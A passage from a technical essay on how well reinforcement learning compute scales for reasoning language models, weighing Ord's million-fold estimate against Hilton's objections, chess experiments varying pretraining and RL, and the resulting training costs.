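The GRPO run is a poor baseline. Khatri and colleagues report that it became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts ran out of tokens before finishing, so some of the difference in slope comes from that instability. Well-tuned recipes differed much less. When ScaleRL's ingredients were removed one at a time, every version still approached about the same ceiling. Replacing its loss function with that of DAPO, a common alternative, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Whether OpenAI could double its slope depends on whether its 2024 recipe was closer to the GRPO baseline or to ScaleRL, and OpenAI hasn't published that. The o3 curve continued at about o1's slope, which gives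 no sign of a large improvement between those two models.

The curves also have very different shapes. In Khatri and colleagues' largest experiments, the fitted values of B range from 1.09 to 2.44. By the formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 13 times as much for the lowest B and 3 times for the highest. A pass-rate curve running from 0 to 100% that took 10,000 times as much compute to go from 20% to 80% would have a B of only 0.3.

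ScaleRL's standard run rises steeply at first, but it has a ceiling of 61% and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. By 16,000 GPU-hours the model has made 97% of the gain the recipe can give, and another tenfold increase in compute would add almost nothing. The ScaleRL runs trained one model repeatedly on the same collection of about 52,000 problems, while OpenAI's curve joins two models and may include changes in the training problems. The ScaleRL slope, measured over one order of magnitude of compute, is therefore weak evidence about the slope of OpenAI's curve, which covers four.

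Recipes that look better early can also end up worse. Increasing the maximum attempt length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the model's ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint. A comparison of slopes at a few thousand GPU-hours would therefore have favored the shorter limit. Larger batches had a similar effect.

Once a model nears its ceiling, more RL compute under the same recipe can't match any further increase in pretraining. Changing the pretrained model can raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its weights for each token. Its ceiling was 71%, and it overtook the smaller model with one-sixth of the RL compute. RL compute therefore improves a better pretrained model more. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining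 to Post-Training*, also find that the RL slope rises with the amount of pretraining.

The comparison through inference also fails on tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Epoch AI points out that RL has made some such tasks possible, and cites many of the long tasks that METR uses. On these tasks, no increase in inference matches the increase in RL, so the comparison can't give an equivalent increase in pretraining.

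### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

Ord's calculation multiplies two exponents. Let c be the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute worth one order of magnitude of pretraining, and k the number of orders of magnitude of RL compute worth one of inference. The exchange rate for a hundredfold increase in pretraining is then

$$\text{RL factor} = 100^{\,c \times k}$$

Ord's values are c = 1.5 and k = 2, which give 100³, or a million. Doubling the RL slope reduces k to 1.

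| Inference increase worth 100 times more pretraining | RL increase needed, with Ord's RL slope (k = 2) | RL increase needed, with twice that slope (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (one to one) | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 225 times (Jones's Hex result) | 50,000 times | 225 times |
| 1,000 times (Ord's figure) | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 10,000 times (the top of the published range) | 100,000,000 times | 10,000 times |

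A one-to-one conversion reduces Ord's figure from 1,000,000 to 10,000, and doubling the slope instead reduces it to 1,000. With both changes, RL scales exactly as well as pretraining. The lower left and upper right corners of the table differ by a factor of a million, although each assumption has some support in published work.

Reducing RL compute by a constant factor doesn't change these numbers. If a new recipe gets every result with a third of the RL compute, the curve shifts left on a logarithmic axis but keeps its slope, so the developer still has to multiply RL compute by the same factor for the next gain. Only a steeper curve lowers k, so a method reported to be "three times more efficient" hasn't necessarily improved the exchange rate.

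### Which number is reliable?

The best-supported figure is that, for OpenAI's models from o1 to o3 on competition mathematics, tenfold more RL compute gave about the same gain as 3 times more inference compute. The o1 chart, the o3 chart and the token comparison are all consistent with this, but they come from one company, and the token comparison may attribute gains from other improvements to RL compute. The figure of 10,000 times more RL compute to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute comes from applying this ratio four times in succession, and it should be read as "several thousand or more".

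The support for the million-fold figure for a GPT-sized step is much weaker. The sources Ord cites for the inference conversion don't establish 1,000, and the two measured values are near 200. With his own RL slope, that gives an exchange rate in the tens of thousands, which is the best single estimate but could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. In a comment on Ord's essay, Jacob Hilton, who has studied scaling laws for RL, guessed that each order of magnitude of pretraining is worth 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude of RL instead of 3, which would make the exchange rate 1,000 to 10,000.

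All of these estimates are based on a few benchmarks, mainly in mathematics and science. Ord suspects that RL improves abilities outside its training tasks less than pretraining does. If so, matching all the gains from a GPT-sized step in pretraining takes more RL compute than matching the gains on the AIME, but AIME scores cannot show how much more.

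## Does the thin signal explain the poor returns to compute?

Ord connected his two arguments about RL in a single sentence, writing after his million-fold estimate that such weak scaling "fits with the extreme information inefficiency of RL training". By his count, RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. He kept the sentence in the November 2025 revision.

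Jacob Hilton objected in a comment on the essay that a constant handicap can't explain a weak slope, however large the handicap is.

### A constant handicap moves the curve sideways

Suppose that performance P rises by s points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute C, and that RL gets only 1/h as much out of each FLOP. An RL run with compute C then performs like a pretraining run with compute C/h:

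$$P = P_0 + s \log_{10}\frac{C}{h} = (P_0 - s \log_{10} h) + s \log_{10} C$$

The handicap h appears only in the constant term. With s = 15 points and h = 10,000, if pretraining reaches 40% with 10²⁰ FLOP and 55% with 10²¹, RL reaches 40% with 10²⁴ and 55% with 10²⁵. RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to reach each score, but it still gains 15 points from each tenfold increase. The exchange rate therefore doesn't depend on h.

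A constant handicap also gets the starting point wrong. It would make RL expensive from the beginning, whereas Ord puts the RL compute of the first reasoning models at roughly 1% of their pretraining compute. RL began cheaply and then scaled weakly. (The comparison is loose, because RL starts from a model that pretraining has already improved.)

An earlier experiment fits Hilton's argument. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct label. They also credited each reward to earlier labels, over a horizon that they varied from 1 to 256. This adds noise to the gradient roughly in proportion to the horizon, and a larger batch can average it out. As expected, the number of labels needed for 99% accuracy grew almost linearly with the horizon, except at the shortest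 horizons. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the compute by a constant, and had little effect on the exponent that relates compute to the best network size. The task was very simple, since each digit was independent of the last and the network had nothing to explore.

The curve becomes flatter only if the handicap h grows during training. If h is proportional to C^q, the slope falls from s to s(1 − q). Ord's exchange rate implies a slope one-third as steep as pretraining's, so q would be 2/3. Over a million-fold increase in RL compute, the handicap would then have to grow 10,000-fold.

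Hilton suggested three reasons why information per FLOP might fall faster in RL than in pretraining: episodes get longer, pass rates approach 100%, and the model overfits to its training tasks.

### Longer episodes

With one verdict per episode, information per token falls if episodes get longer during training. Suppose the length of the n-th episode is proportional to n^k. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so after n episodes

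$$C \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} i^k \approx \frac{n^{k+1}}{k+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \propto C^{1/(k+1)}$$

If performance rises by s points for every tenfold increase in the number of episodes, then

$$P = \text{constant} + \frac{s}{k+1} \log_{10} C$$

The gain per tenfold increase in compute is divided by k + 1. If episode length is constant, k is 0 and the gain doesn't change. If k is 1, doubling the number of episodes takes four times the compute, so the gain halves.

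Ord worked out the k = 1 case in his reply to Hilton, using DeepSeek's chart of R1-Zero's average attempt length, and Hilton extended it to any k. Ord read the chart as a steady rise from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, but he mistook its 8,000 training steps for episodes, which gave him about one token per episode. Each step in *DeepSeek-R1* updates the model once using 512 attempts, so 8,000 steps are about 4.1 million episodes, and the length grew by about one token for every 480 of them. The mistake doesn't affect k, because every step has the same number of attempts, so a length that rises linearly with steps also rises linearly with episodes.

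The starting length matters because a line that starts at 500 tokens isn't strictly proportional to n. By Ord's reading, the average length was about 1,350 tokens at step 800, when the model had written about 0.4 billion tokens in total. By step 8,000 the total was about 19 billion. Ten times as many steps took 51 times as many tokens, so the slope shrank by a factor of 1.7 (log₁₀ 51) instead of 2. The estimate leaves out the end of the run, where length and performance both jumped after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200.

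The derivation also assumes that performance depends only on the number of episodes, which is doubtful because longer answers raise scores too. At o1's inference slope of 30 points per tenfold increase, going from 500 to 9,000 tokens would account for about 38 of the 62 points that R1-Zero gained on the AIME. This figure is rough because the slope comes from a different company's model. But even if the true figure is only half as large, the longer answers that are supposed to slow R1-Zero's progress also produced about 30% of its gain.

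Some of the lengthening is probably unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that can lengthen answers artificially. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so it penalises each token of a long failed attempt less than each token of a short one. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) traces redundant reasoning to easy questions on which the model learns to keep deliberating. Its method cuts off unusually long attempts in groups where every attempt is correct, which reduced token use to 21.6% of its previous level while raising accuracy.

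Hilton pointed out that developers could limit episode length in this way, but have less reason to when good tasks are scarcer than compute. Episodes also don't always get much longer during RL. The search agent's episodes in *K2-Horizon* grew by only 15%, which would barely change the slope.

### Pass rates and limited tasks

Hilton was unsure whether pass rates approaching 100% hurt RL more than rising accuracy hurts pretraining, and noted that harder tasks can offset the effect in both.

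The thin signal probably isn't the main reason for R1-Zero's slope. A pass-or-fail verdict carries 0.62 bits of information at the run's initial AIME pass rate of 15.6%, and 0.76 bits at the final rate of 77.9%. These figures are calculated from average pass rates, so they don't account for problems the model always or never solves, whose verdicts carry no information.

Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which each episode ends in success or failure. Once about two-thirds of episodes succeeded, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.40 on the easy setting and −0.48 on the hard one. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the ratio by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The power law still fitted well even though each episode's outcome carried less information as the success rate rose.

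When the training tasks differ from the benchmark, each episode helps less on the benchmark as the model overfits to the peculiarities of its tasks. Hilton thought this currently lowers RL's returns, because RL compute started so small that companies could increase it far more cheaply than they could write new tasks. As RL compute becomes expensive, he expects companies to spend more on tasks as well, which should move the slope back towards pretraining's.

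The evidence on overfitting is mixed. R1-Zero went through its problems only 1.6 times, so repetition can't have mattered much there. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. It fitted curves to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350. The maths-only model's performance stayed close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute, while the model trained on both levelled off, even on maths benchmarks. If a lack of variety were the main cause of levelling off, the maths-only model should have levelled off first. But with only one run of each, noise could explain the difference.

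### Three exponents

Because of these effects, Hilton guesses that the power is 1.5 to 2, compared with Ord's 3. If the power is D, matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining compute takes 100^D times more RL compute.

| Power D | RL increase worth 100 times more pretraining | Growth in episode length that would produce this power by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same slope as pretraining) | 100 times | None |
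| 1.5 (Hilton's lower figure) | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 2 (Hilton's higher figure) | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times |

In every row the model makes 100 times as many attempts, and the rest of the extra compute goes into making each attempt longer. Episodes that started at R1-Zero's 500 tokens would have to reach 5 million tokens to produce Ord's power through length alone. Hilton's figures are an informed guess, and he added that the gap could be even smaller in some kinds of training, for example with a fixed episode length.

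Ord largely accepted the objection. He replied that he had drawn a qualitative connection between two inefficiencies that both look very large, and agreed that the theory doesn't have quite the right shape to explain the measurements. But he noticed that longer episodes might explain the mismatch. If inference compute scaled as well as pretraining compute, the 1.5 in his calculation would become 1, and the halved slope from growing episodes would fully explain the measurements.

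The measured conversions come fairly close to that condition. Jones's Hex experiments imply about 1.18 instead of 1.5, which makes the total power about 2.4. Episode growth like R1-Zero's would explain a factor of 1.7 and leave a factor of 1.4 unexplained. This explanation holds only if the attempts of OpenAI's models lengthened during training about as much as R1-Zero's, and OpenAI hasn't published those lengths.

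### A flat slope without a bit count

The straight lines on these charts can also arise for reasons unrelated to bits. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out, with RL shifting probability towards the strategies that work. Under the assumptions of their proof, the probability u of picking a working strategy grows at a rate proportional to u²(1 − u)². Growth is slow at first, fastest at 50% and slow again near 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, u follows an S-shaped curve that a straight line fits with an error below 1% over stretches of up to 30 percentage points.

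The same formula could explain why a benchmark curve is so flat. A strategy that starts with a 1% chance takes about 108 units of compute to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 1,013. Each rise is abrupt once it begins. For example, the strategy that started at 1% goes from 20% to 80% with only 13% more compute. Suppose a benchmark's problems had starting chances spread evenly over many powers of ten, and learning one didn't help with the others. Each tenfold increase in compute would then add the next group of problems, and the curve would be flatter the more widely the starting chances were spread. This explanation goes beyond the proof, which covers only a single training problem. But the proof ignores sampling noise, so the amount of information per episode plays no part in the result.

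Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers all RL. In their Craftax experiments, a smaller network overtook a larger one at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and fell behind again by 10¹⁵. They suspect that the agents had stopped fighting enemies once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another didn't require a larger network, and the smaller one could play more for the same compute. The final tenfold increase in compute added about 98 rating points, less than half the 224 that the fitted slope predicted.

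To test directly whether longer episodes cause the weak returns, one could scale RL compute on the same tasks twice, once with a fixed episode length and once with episodes allowed to grow. If they do, performance should rise more steeply with compute in the fixed-length run when both models answer with the same number of tokens.

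## What happens when pretraining and reinforcement learning compute are varied together?

Ord and Hilton estimated their exchange rates by comparing finished models, mostly via inference compute. Measuring the rate directly would require pretraining many models by different amounts, giving each of them RL and comparing the results at every stage. This would take far too much compute with commercial models. Shen and colleagues made it feasible in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training small language models on chess.

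### The chess models

The researchers represented chess games as text with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. Before pretraining, they removed every game that included a position from their training or test puzzles. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 33,000 puzzles to teach the models to write out several possible lines of play before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models with RL on 62,300 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the right solution and 0 for anything else.

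The RL algorithm was GRPO, with eight attempts at each of 256 puzzles per step. A 2,000-step run therefore includes 4.1 million attempts, not far below R1-Zero's 5.3 million. For a model with 50 million weights, such a run takes only about 160 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip.

Shen and colleagues count 6 FLOP per weight for each pretraining token and 10 for each RL token. The 10 consist of 2 to generate the token, 6 to train on it and 2 to run a frozen copy of the model, which is used to keep the trained model from drifting too far.

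The card for the released models, pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, lists pass rates after SFT and before RL. Five of the models used almost the same pretraining compute, about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but divided it differently between size and data:

| Weights | Pretraining tokens | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 40 billion | 10.0% | 46.4% |
| 50 million | 17 billion | 20.6% | 66.8% |
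| 100 million | 8 billion | 23.5% | 67.7% |
| 200 million | 4 billion | 29.5% | 73.3% |
| 680 million | 1.2 billion | 26.6% | 66.9% |

The smallest model had far more data than it could use, and the largest had too little. A law relating RL to pretraining therefore has to account for both model size and data.

### A joint law

Shen and colleagues fitted their law to 36 RL runs, which started from models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights) pretrained on different numbers of tokens:

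$$R = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

R is the pass@1 after RL on puzzles of medium difficulty, N the number of weights and T the number of pretraining tokens. L is the pretraining loss, measured on games the model has not seen. C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference point of 10²⁰ FLOP. At that point the bracket is zero, so f is simply the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The fitted version is

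$$f(L) = 0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85\,L}$$

A model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 reaches a pass rate of about 24%, and one with a loss of 0.45 reaches about 43%. Pretraining loss predicted the pass rate better after a lot of RL than before any.

The slope g is the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues model it as a constant plus two terms, one proportional to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and the other to the logarithm of the model's size.

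The researchers refitted the law four times, each time leaving out one model size. The coefficient for tokens, β_g, stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, so ten times more pretraining tokens made the RL curve steeper by about 1.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. The coefficient for model size was smaller and less certain, ranging from 0.004 to 0.014.

So pretraining helps twice. It raises the level that a given amount of RL reaches, and it makes further RL more productive.

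To test the law, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 points when they used only the model's size and token count, and 1.0 point when they also used its measured loss. When they left out all the 680-million-weight models, the typical error was 4.8 points, which is a better guide to the law's accuracy on larger models. The slope was harder to predict than the level, partly because some RL curves were almost flat.

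Timing may also explain part of the link between pretraining tokens and slope. The law is a straight-line approximation to Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. A poorly pretrained model may still be on the flat early part of its curve when a better pretrained one has reached the steep part. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models soon neared their ceiling, which lowered their measured slopes. Even so, the slope generally rose with pretraining tokens across the puzzle sets.

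### How much RL equals ten times more pretraining?

Suppose a developer keeps the model's size fixed and multiplies its pretraining tokens by ten, which lowers the loss from L to L′. By the law, the pass rate rises by f(L′) − f(L), plus the effect of the steeper slope. More RL on the original model gives the same gain when RL compute grows by a factor x, where

$$\log_{10} x = \frac{f(L') - f(L) + \beta_g\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})}{g(N,T)}$$

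To use the formula, we need to know how the loss falls. Shen and colleagues fitted the loss as a sum of three parts. The first is a floor of 0.412 that no chess model of this kind can get below. The second shrinks with model size. The third shrinks with data in proportion to T^−0.679, where T is the number of tokens, so ten times more tokens divide it by 4.8.

Suppose a model pretrained on 500 million tokens has a loss of 0.50, of which 0.05 is the data part. Pretraining on 5 billion tokens instead lowers the loss to about 0.46 and raises the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL from 24.2% to 38.1%. If the original model gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, it needs about 600 times as much RL compute (10^(13.9/5)) to catch up.

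The factor of 600 assumes a slope of 5 points and is very sensitive to that assumption. With a slope of 4 points the factor is about 3,000, and with 7 points it is about 100. The factor is also smaller with less RL. At 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL, the better-pretrained model has gained less from its steeper curve, so its lead is 3.4 points smaller and the factor is about 130.

The exchange rate is very different for another tenfold increase in pretraining tokens, from 5 billion to 50 billion at the same model size. The loss falls only to 0.452, because little of the part that depends on data is left. The pass rate rises by 4 points. The slope is now 6.7 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, so about 4 times as much RL would produce the same gain. The extra pretraining would help more if the developer also enlarged the model. Under this law, the exchange rate depends on the model's size and on how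 much pretraining and RL it has already had.

### The best share for RL

Shen and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

For larger models, they used the law to predict the results of training runs without carrying them out. They tried about 400 ways of splitting each of 260 total compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, across 13 model sizes. In the best predicted runs, RL's share of compute rose from about 20% for the 50-million-weight model to about 28% for the 680-million-weight one. Adding RL didn't noticeably change the best balance between model size and pretraining tokens.

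The predicted pass rate hardly changes when RL gets somewhat more or less than the best share of compute, so these percentages are rough. The upward trend is better supported, since the whole range of nearly optimal shares moved up as the budget grew.

The shares also give a second estimate of the exchange rate, one that doesn't assume a slope. At the best split, the last FLOP of pretraining adds as much as the last FLOP of RL, because otherwise moving compute from one to the other would help. So 1% more pretraining compute improves the model as much as (1 − s)/s per cent more RL compute, where s is RL's share of compute at that split (ignoring the small amount used for SFT).

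| Model | RL's best share | Extra RL compute worth 1% more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights, small budget | 5% | 19% |
| 20 million weights, large budget | 32% | 2.1% |
| 50 million weights, on the frontier | 20% | 4% |
| 680 million weights, on the frontier | 28% | 2.6% |

The last column is the exponent that Ord estimates at 3 and Hilton at 1.5 to 2. If the figures on the frontier held over a tenfold increase in pretraining, that increase would have the same effect as 10,000 times more RL for the 50-million-weight model and about 370 times more for the 680-million-weight one. In practice these factors would be lower, because pretraining has diminishing returns.

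Ord's figure lies inside this range, but that is weak support for it, because the power falls as budgets grow and the largest of these budgets is 10²¹ FLOP. Shen and colleagues also warn against using their exponents as predictions for language models. Their qualitative result is more useful. Along the predicted frontier, 1% more pretraining compute helped more than 1% more RL compute, and the difference shrank with scale.

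### What RL did to the models' play

These results are all for pass@1. RL did not consistently raise pass@16, which depended more on pretraining. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics and interpreted it as evidence that RL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Chess positions have few legal moves, so researchers can work out the probability a model gives to each one. Shen and colleagues did this for a model with 50 million weights, before RL and at several points during it, by sampling 128 lines of reasoning for each puzzle.

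RL sharpened the model's move probabilities on average. Uniform sharpening would raise each move's old probability to the same power and rescale the results. The best-fitting power rose to 1.35 after 750 steps, but it accounted for only about 17% of the change. In some positions RL sharpened the model's choices a great deal, and in others it rearranged them.

The researchers then sorted the puzzles by what happened to the correct move:

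- On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three already, and RL made it more likely.
- On hard puzzles, RL more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three.
- RL also more often strengthened a wrong favourite on hard puzzles, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

One hard puzzle shows both effects seen at that level. After pretraining, the model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the correct one remained unlikely. During RL, the correct move became the most likely, while another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

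The researchers attribute the flat pass@16 to gains from rescued moves offsetting losses from strengthened mistakes. A model that becomes more confident in a wrong move will repeat it in most of its 16 attempts.

The rescued moves are weaker evidence of new abilities than they might seem, because "below 5%" includes moves that the model would find fairly easily in many attempts. A move with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of turning up at least once in 256 attempts, so under Yue and colleagues' test it would count as something the model could already do. The finding does show that RL can do more than strengthen the model's first choice, since it can also promote an option from far down the model's ranking.

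In their written reasoning, the models also considered more and better candidate moves, and became more likely to choose the best of them. They didn't look further ahead, and even after 1,000 steps few attempts contained the full solution to puzzles that needed four or more correct moves. RL improved the models' choice among short lines of play faster than it improved their ability to calculate long ones.

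### A check on mathematics

To test whether the pattern extends beyond chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with about a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions of the model from this run, after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of training. They then gave each version one pass of SFT on worked solutions and up to 3,000 steps of RL on maths problems.

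On 500 held-out problems, a lower pretraining loss again went with a higher pass rate after RL, and the slope of the RL curve rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The check supports the form of the law but can't confirm the effect of model size, because it used only one size. The researchers did not use it to estimate the best share of compute for RL. Since most of the pretraining text was mathematical, the check also can't separate the benefit of more pretraining from the benefit of seeing more mathematics.

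### Why the law can't be extended to frontier budgets

The law is a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, and the researchers fitted it to models that were still improving. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a pass rate has to level off.

The formula can predict pass rates above 100%. If the slope is 5 points at 500 million pretraining tokens, as in the earlier example, it would grow to about 12.6 points at the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3. At the lowest possible loss, f is 68%, so 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, which is 10,000 times the reference amount, would give a pass rate of about 119%. With very little RL, the formula can also predict a pass rate below the model's pass rate before RL. The researchers had to set a minimum in their budget calculations to prevent this.

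The real ceilings are much lower than 100%. Most of the 20-million-weight models had about 5,000 steps of RL, while the larger ones typically had 1,000 or 2,000, according to *Chess-RL-Models*, Pre2Post-Chess-RL's list of released checkpoints. Only the small models trained long enough to show where they would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained models. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the ceilings of larger models would take about ten times more RL compute per run.

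Models pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP used 10,000 times the largest total compute budget in the chess calculations. As compute increases to that scale, the best share for RL might keep rising, level off or fall, depending on when the ceilings take effect. Chess also differs from ordinary language in that solutions can be checked exactly and playing well doesn't depend on facts about the world.

### Other experiments that vary both stages

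Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used much larger models, but varied only their size. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights by RL on more than 50,000 maths problems, three times in each configuration. In place of the pass rate they fitted the failure rate F:

$$\log F = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

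Here C is RL compute, E(N) sets the starting level, and K_max and N₀ are constants. If k is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by about a fifth, for example from 60% to 48%. This form cannot predict a pass rate above 100%, so it is safer to extrapolate than the chess law, although it has no ceiling below 100%.

Larger models learned faster, as in the chess experiments, but the advantage levelled off after about 32 billion weights. At small budgets the 32-billion-weight model beat the 72-billion-weight one, because the same compute allowed more training steps. The formula fitted Llama 3 models equally well.

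Hilton had suggested a shortage of tasks as one reason for weak returns, and Tan and colleagues also tested how much this matters. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and drew them from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. A lack of variety within one subject therefore seems unlikely to make gains level off during a run of ordinary length.

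Experiments that vary pretraining suggest that RL needs some pretraining first, but they differ on how much. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started RL at intermediate points in the pretraining of a model with a billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, RL was effective after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and RL alone often matched SFT followed by RL. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude those runs. On harder problems, the mix of pretraining data mattered more than the model's size. Shen and colleagues found that starting RL too early brought limited gains in chess. The two results are compatible if a few billion tokens are enough for simple word problems but not for harder tasks.

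The remaining disagreement is over whether more pretraining increases or reduces the gains from RL. Under the chess law, RL improves a model faster the more it was pretrained. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the gain from RL shrank as pretraining covered more of the difficult problems. RL helped most when pretraining had included a limited share of them, such as 20% of problems with 7 to 10 operations. In that case, RL raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

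An S-shaped curve would produce both results. A model that is just starting to succeed gains more from RL as pretraining improves it, while a model that can already do most of the task gains less because it has little room left to improve. The low slopes of the strongest chess models on the easiest puzzles fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues similarly explain why gains from later training level off in earlier multi-stage experiments. They argue that if the pass rate after RL follows the pretraining loss, diminishing returns in the loss carry over to the pass rate.

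The 22-point rise in pass@128 also contrasts with the flat pass@16 in chess. Where pass@128 rose, RL widened the range of problems the model could solve at all, perhaps because pretraining had supplied all the steps and only longer combinations of them were missing. In chess, general language models may lack even the steps. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained such models on chess by RL, and they levelled off far below expert players, which the paper attributes to how little they had learned about chess in pretraining.

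For agents, the evidence is still too limited to draw conclusions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared a model with and without extra mid-training on 100 billion tokens. Before RL, the mid-trained version solved 63.2% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the other solved 61.2%. After 20 steps of GRPO, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%. The mid-trained version stayed ahead, but neither version improved, so the test can't show whether mid-training makes RL more productive.

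## What does this imply for the cost of further scaling?

Scaling RL added little to total training compute at first because RL used so little to begin with. In an example from Ord, OpenAI's tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. By his rule of thumb, the tenfold increase improved performance as much as letting the model write three times as many reasoning tokens, which would have tripled the cost of every answer.

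The price of the next tenfold increase depends on where RL stands. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, multiplying RL by ten multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute before the increase | Total before (pretraining = 1) | Total after | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
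| Equal to pretraining | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If the RL curve stays straight on a logarithmic axis, the developer gets the same gain in every row.

In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that the third row already applied, since the bar for RL compute was about as large as the one for pretraining. If a FLOP of RL costs twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining, as Epoch AI's estimates of chip use imply, a tenfold increase in RL compute from that point raises the total cost sevenfold, which is more than the increase in total compute.

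Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase, which he thought necessary for a GPT-sized gain, would multiply the total cost by about a million. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 chips in one data centre, and he illustrated the increase as xAI replacing each chip with five data centres of that size and running them on five years of the world's electricity. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the point where RL uses as much compute as pretraining. He wrote that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that scaling RL would no longer be cheap after that.

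The conclusion holds even at a much better exchange rate. The measured inference conversions support a rate of 50,000 better than a million, and at that rate the total would still grow 25,000-fold, to five billion chips. At 1,000, the most favourable rate Jacob Hilton suggested, it would grow 500-fold.

### The best split between pretraining and RL

These sums assume that RL supplies the whole gain. A developer with a larger budget would normally spend more on both. Suppose performance G depends on pretraining spending P and RL spending R as

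$$G = a \log_{10} P + b \log_{10} R, \qquad P + R = B$$

where a is the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining, b the gain from a tenfold increase in RL, and B the budget. The last dollar of pretraining adds an amount proportional to a/P, and the last dollar of RL an amount proportional to b/R. As in the chess study, the two are equal at the best split. Therefore

$$\frac{R}{B} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

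Ord's million-fold estimate makes b one-third of a, because RL needs three orders of magnitude more compute to match the gain from one order of magnitude more pretraining compute. RL's best share of the compute budget is then a quarter, whatever the budget's size. RL's poor returns are therefore a reason to give it less compute than pretraining, but not a reason to stop scaling it.

The table applies the formula to the earlier estimates of the power D = a/b. The last two columns show how much the total budget must grow to match the gain from 100 times more pretraining.

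| Power D | RL's best share | Budget growth if both grow together | Budget growth if only RL grows, starting from equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Hilton's lower figure) | 40% | 16 times | 500 times |
| 2 (Hilton's higher figure) | 33% | 22 times | 5,000 times |
| 2.35 (Ord's RL slope, Jones's inference conversion) | 30% | 25 times | 25,000 times |
| 3 (Ord) | 25% | 32 times | 500,000 times |

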